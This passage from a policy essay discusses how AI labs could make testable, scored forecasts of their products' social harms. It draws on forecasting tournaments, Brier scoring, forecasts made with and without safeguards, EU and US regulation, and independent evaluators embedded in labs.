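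Forecasters can also get ideas about possible harms from news reports. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 outlets and trained two language models on the harms the articles described. They judged the models' output on qualities such as coherence, relevance and plausibility. A small model trained this way did about as well as the much larger GPT-4, and it produced some types of harm that models without this training omitted. However, judging plausibility is still a matter of opinion, and a model trained on news will tend to omit the slow or hidden harms that journalists miss.

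In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied successes as well as failures, which avoided a common weakness. Of their 774 cases, 261 involved harm and the rest were ordinary uses of AI. They used these cases to chart risky combinations, such as a task that needs near-perfect accuracy and a model that can't deliver it. However, they tried the charts on only six case studies and excluded deliberate misuse, which is prominent among recorded incidents. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tested three existing assessment forms on hypothetical systems in a classroom and found that the forms could help people imagine harms.

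Researchers could test a forecasting tool by having it list ten harms for each of 100 products at launch, sealing the lists for two years, and then counting how many of each product's actual harms were on its list. They should also count how many were on the list for a different product chosen at random. If the two counts were similar, the tool would be producing generic warnings.

### What forecasting tournaments have shown

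In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events that will have a clear outcome, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran one in 2022 with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled.

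Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about everything new. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and far more accurate than members of the public. But individually they were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still did not beat the trend. A lab could easily pool several people's forecasts and publish the trend next to them.

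More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four tests but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

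Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI's practical effects by overestimating them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete three laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and the others also had the language models of mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four.

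So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. The result still counts against the forecasts, because the AI group's true success rate plausibly lies only between about 1% and 13%. Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16%, while the virologists' median was 40%. With only 17 virologists, that difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that a lab should rely on subject experts alone.

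Biology experts, however, underestimated the models' test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An AI lab that had forecast the test score perfectly could still have greatly overestimated how much the model would help a novice do laboratory work. Forecasts of social harm need to be checked against social outcomes, because AI test scores are a poor substitute.

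The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect such forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer questions every month. Their median forecast was that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2030. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

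The panel also forecast the losses from cybercrime that Americans report to the FBI. These rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $87 billion, more than either forecast. Because trend rules did well in the 2022 tournament, the experts should get credit only if their forecasts are more accurate than this trend.

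None of these questions about society has been resolved, so there is no evidence yet that tournaments predict AI's social effects accurately. Some of the questions may also be uninformative once resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 and has hardly changed in a decade. A forecaster who predicts no change will probably score well, even if AI makes several million people miserable.

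Forecasts about distant dates are also a problem because a lab needs to learn from one release before the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy.

Even professionals can get the wording of a question wrong. The panel's first report treated answers to one question as the probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each description. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers noticed the error and the Institute corrected the report.

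### Turning a warning into a forecast

"Users may become emotionally reliant on the chatbot" is a typical warning, close to the one OpenAI gave about GPT-4o. To make such a warning testable, a lab has to choose a measure, a threshold and a date.

A suitable survey question already exists. In May 2026, 11% of "AI companion users" said they would rather talk to the AI than to friends or family, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. The center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) defines these users as adults who had used a language model for certain emotional or social purposes in the past six months. They made up 27% of US adults who use the internet, so those who would rather talk to the AI were about 3% of US adults online.

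A lab about to release a new voice feature could then write: "In December 2027, at least 15% of the US adults who use our chatbot for emotional or social purposes will say they would rather talk to it than to friends or family. We give this a 20% chance." The lab should name an outside pollster in advance and fix the sample at 1,000 randomly chosen users. With that sample, chance alone could shift the result by about two points either way, so a 12% threshold would be too close to the starting level of 11%.

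The Brier score measures how far the probability was from what happened, and lower scores are better. The scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't) from the probability and squares the result. If the survey finds 16%, the event has occurred, and the lab, which gave it a probability of 0.2, scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

| Probability given | Score if the threshold is passed | Score if it is not |
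|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A single bad score proves little, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, honest forecasts score better. Suppose a lab makes 100 forecasts about harms that each have a 20% chance, and 20 of the harms occur. If the lab gave 20% every time, its average score is 0.16. If it gave 5% every time to reassure the public, its average is about 0.18, which is worse.

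The Brier score, where lower is better, barely rewards accurate forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a lab that forecasts 1% will average 0.0099, and a lab that forecasts 0% will average 0.0100. Scorers would need an enormous number of forecasts to tell the two apart. The score is therefore much more useful for common harms than for catastrophes.

The voice-feature forecast covers only a rate. The lab should also forecast how many people will be affected, because that number could rise even if the rate fell.

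### Why each forecast needs two versions

At the US mines, forecasts that assumed safeguards would work were much less accurate than forecasts that left safeguards out. A lab can make this assumption visible by publishing both kinds of forecast. Suppose it plans to remind users to take breaks and to suggest that lonely users contact a friend. It might forecast a 40% chance of passing the threshold without these safeguards and a 15% chance with them.

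The gap between the two forecasts shows how much the lab is relying on its safeguards. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will fail completely, its overall forecast should be 22.5% (70% of 15% plus 30% of 40%), rather than the 15% it would prefer to publish.

Having two versions of the forecast also makes a failure easier to explain. If the survey finds 16% and the lab never switched the reminders on, the scorer should use the 40% forecast, which scores 0.36. If the reminders were running, the scorer should use the 15% forecast, which scores 0.72. In that case, the lab knows that it misjudged either the underlying risk or the reminders. It could find out which by switching the reminders on for a random half of users for the first few months and surveying both halves. A lab could reasonably withhold a break reminder from some users in this way, but not a safeguard against suicide.

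The Institute's study of biological risk shows that forecasters can answer questions in this form. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if labs also made their models harder to trick and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. One year's outcome is not enough to score such small probabilities, but readers can see that the experts expected these two safeguards to remove most of the added risk, and can ask whether the safeguards are in place.

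### What present rules require

The EU's Digital Services Act covers everyday social harm most directly. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content, damage to elections and fundamental rights, gender-based violence, and harm to children and to people's physical or mental wellbeing.

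Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including whether it had carried out the special assessment required before launch and sent it to the Commission. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

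The harm was foreseeable, since people had been using AI to make fake sexual images for years. But the duty to assess risks in advance did not prevent it, and the Commission opened its case only after the images had spread. The legal question is whether X adequately assessed the risks. If X had written that some users might misuse the image tools, it would have had a document to show the Commission, but the statement would have been too vague to score as a prediction.

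The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models and focuses on four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider other large-scale risks to public health, fundamental rights and society, so some everyday harms could qualify. They must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but may use words instead of numbers.

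Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Emotional reliance could harm a million people without meeting that definition, because the harm would not occur in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

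| Rule | Harms covered | Check after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Everyday social harm | New assessment and independent audit every year |
| EU code of practice | Mainly catastrophe; other large-scale harm in principle | Monitoring, and a revised report if the reasoning no longer holds |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
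| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

None of these rules appears to require a lab to compare its forecasts with what happened and publish the result. The Digital Services Act comes close, because each year's assessment must cover actual as well as foreseeable effects, but platforms don't have to compare the actual effects with the previous year's predictions. The EU code also comes close, because signatories agree to estimate when they will build a model that reaches the next level of danger, which is a dated forecast, and to keep monitoring the risks after release. An audit, like PwC's reviews of Facebook, could confirm that a lab followed its own framework without testing any of its predictions.

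### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators may be better placed than regulators to make the comparison, because some now work inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

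A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this access could record a lab's forecast before release, later check it against usage data that outsiders never see, and count the predicted harms that did not occur. But labs agree to the arrangement voluntarily, and the agreed scope can limit what evaluators check. An evaluator hired to test whether a model hides its intentions may have no reason to ask whether users are lonelier, and redacting the number of people affected would make a forecast impossible to score.

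### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for a large lab, since surveying 1,000 users costs very little compared with training a model. Repeated surveys and a panel of forecasters could be a burden for a small developer. Frequent model releases are a harder problem, because a survey a year later may describe a model that nobody uses any more. A lab can avoid this by making forecasts about a product, such as its chatbot, and updating them with each new model, but it will then be harder to tell which model caused a change.

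A stronger objection is that written forecasts could be used against a company in court. In the New Mexico cases, Meta's own documents helped to prove that it knew about harms. A lab that writes "30% chance of serious emotional dependence" and releases the product anyway gives future plaintiffs strong evidence, which a rival can avoid creating by never assessing the risk. California's law bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. This gives honest forecasters some protection, but it doesn't cover forecasts of everyday harm in private lawsuits. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using registered forecasts as evidence, but injured people would then find it harder to prove that a company had ignored a known danger.

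A lab that chooses its own questions can also look accurate without being candid. It could publish 50 forecasts of harms that would never happen, give each a 1% chance, and get an almost perfect average score of 0.0001. Thresholds are just as easy to manipulate. A lab that expects 16% of users to prefer its chatbot to their friends can set the threshold at 30% and truthfully report a low risk. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions and thresholds, and use the same ones for every lab so that the scores are comparable.

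Labs could still understate the probabilities. If a regulator blocked any release with a forecast above 20%, labs would have a strong incentive to write 19%, just as mining companies forecast clean water for nearly every mine once a permit depended on it. Independent forecasters could answer the same questions with the same information, before seeing the lab's numbers. If the lab's forecasts were consistently lower and the independent forecasts were consistently more accurate, everyone would know how far to adjust the lab's next forecast upward.
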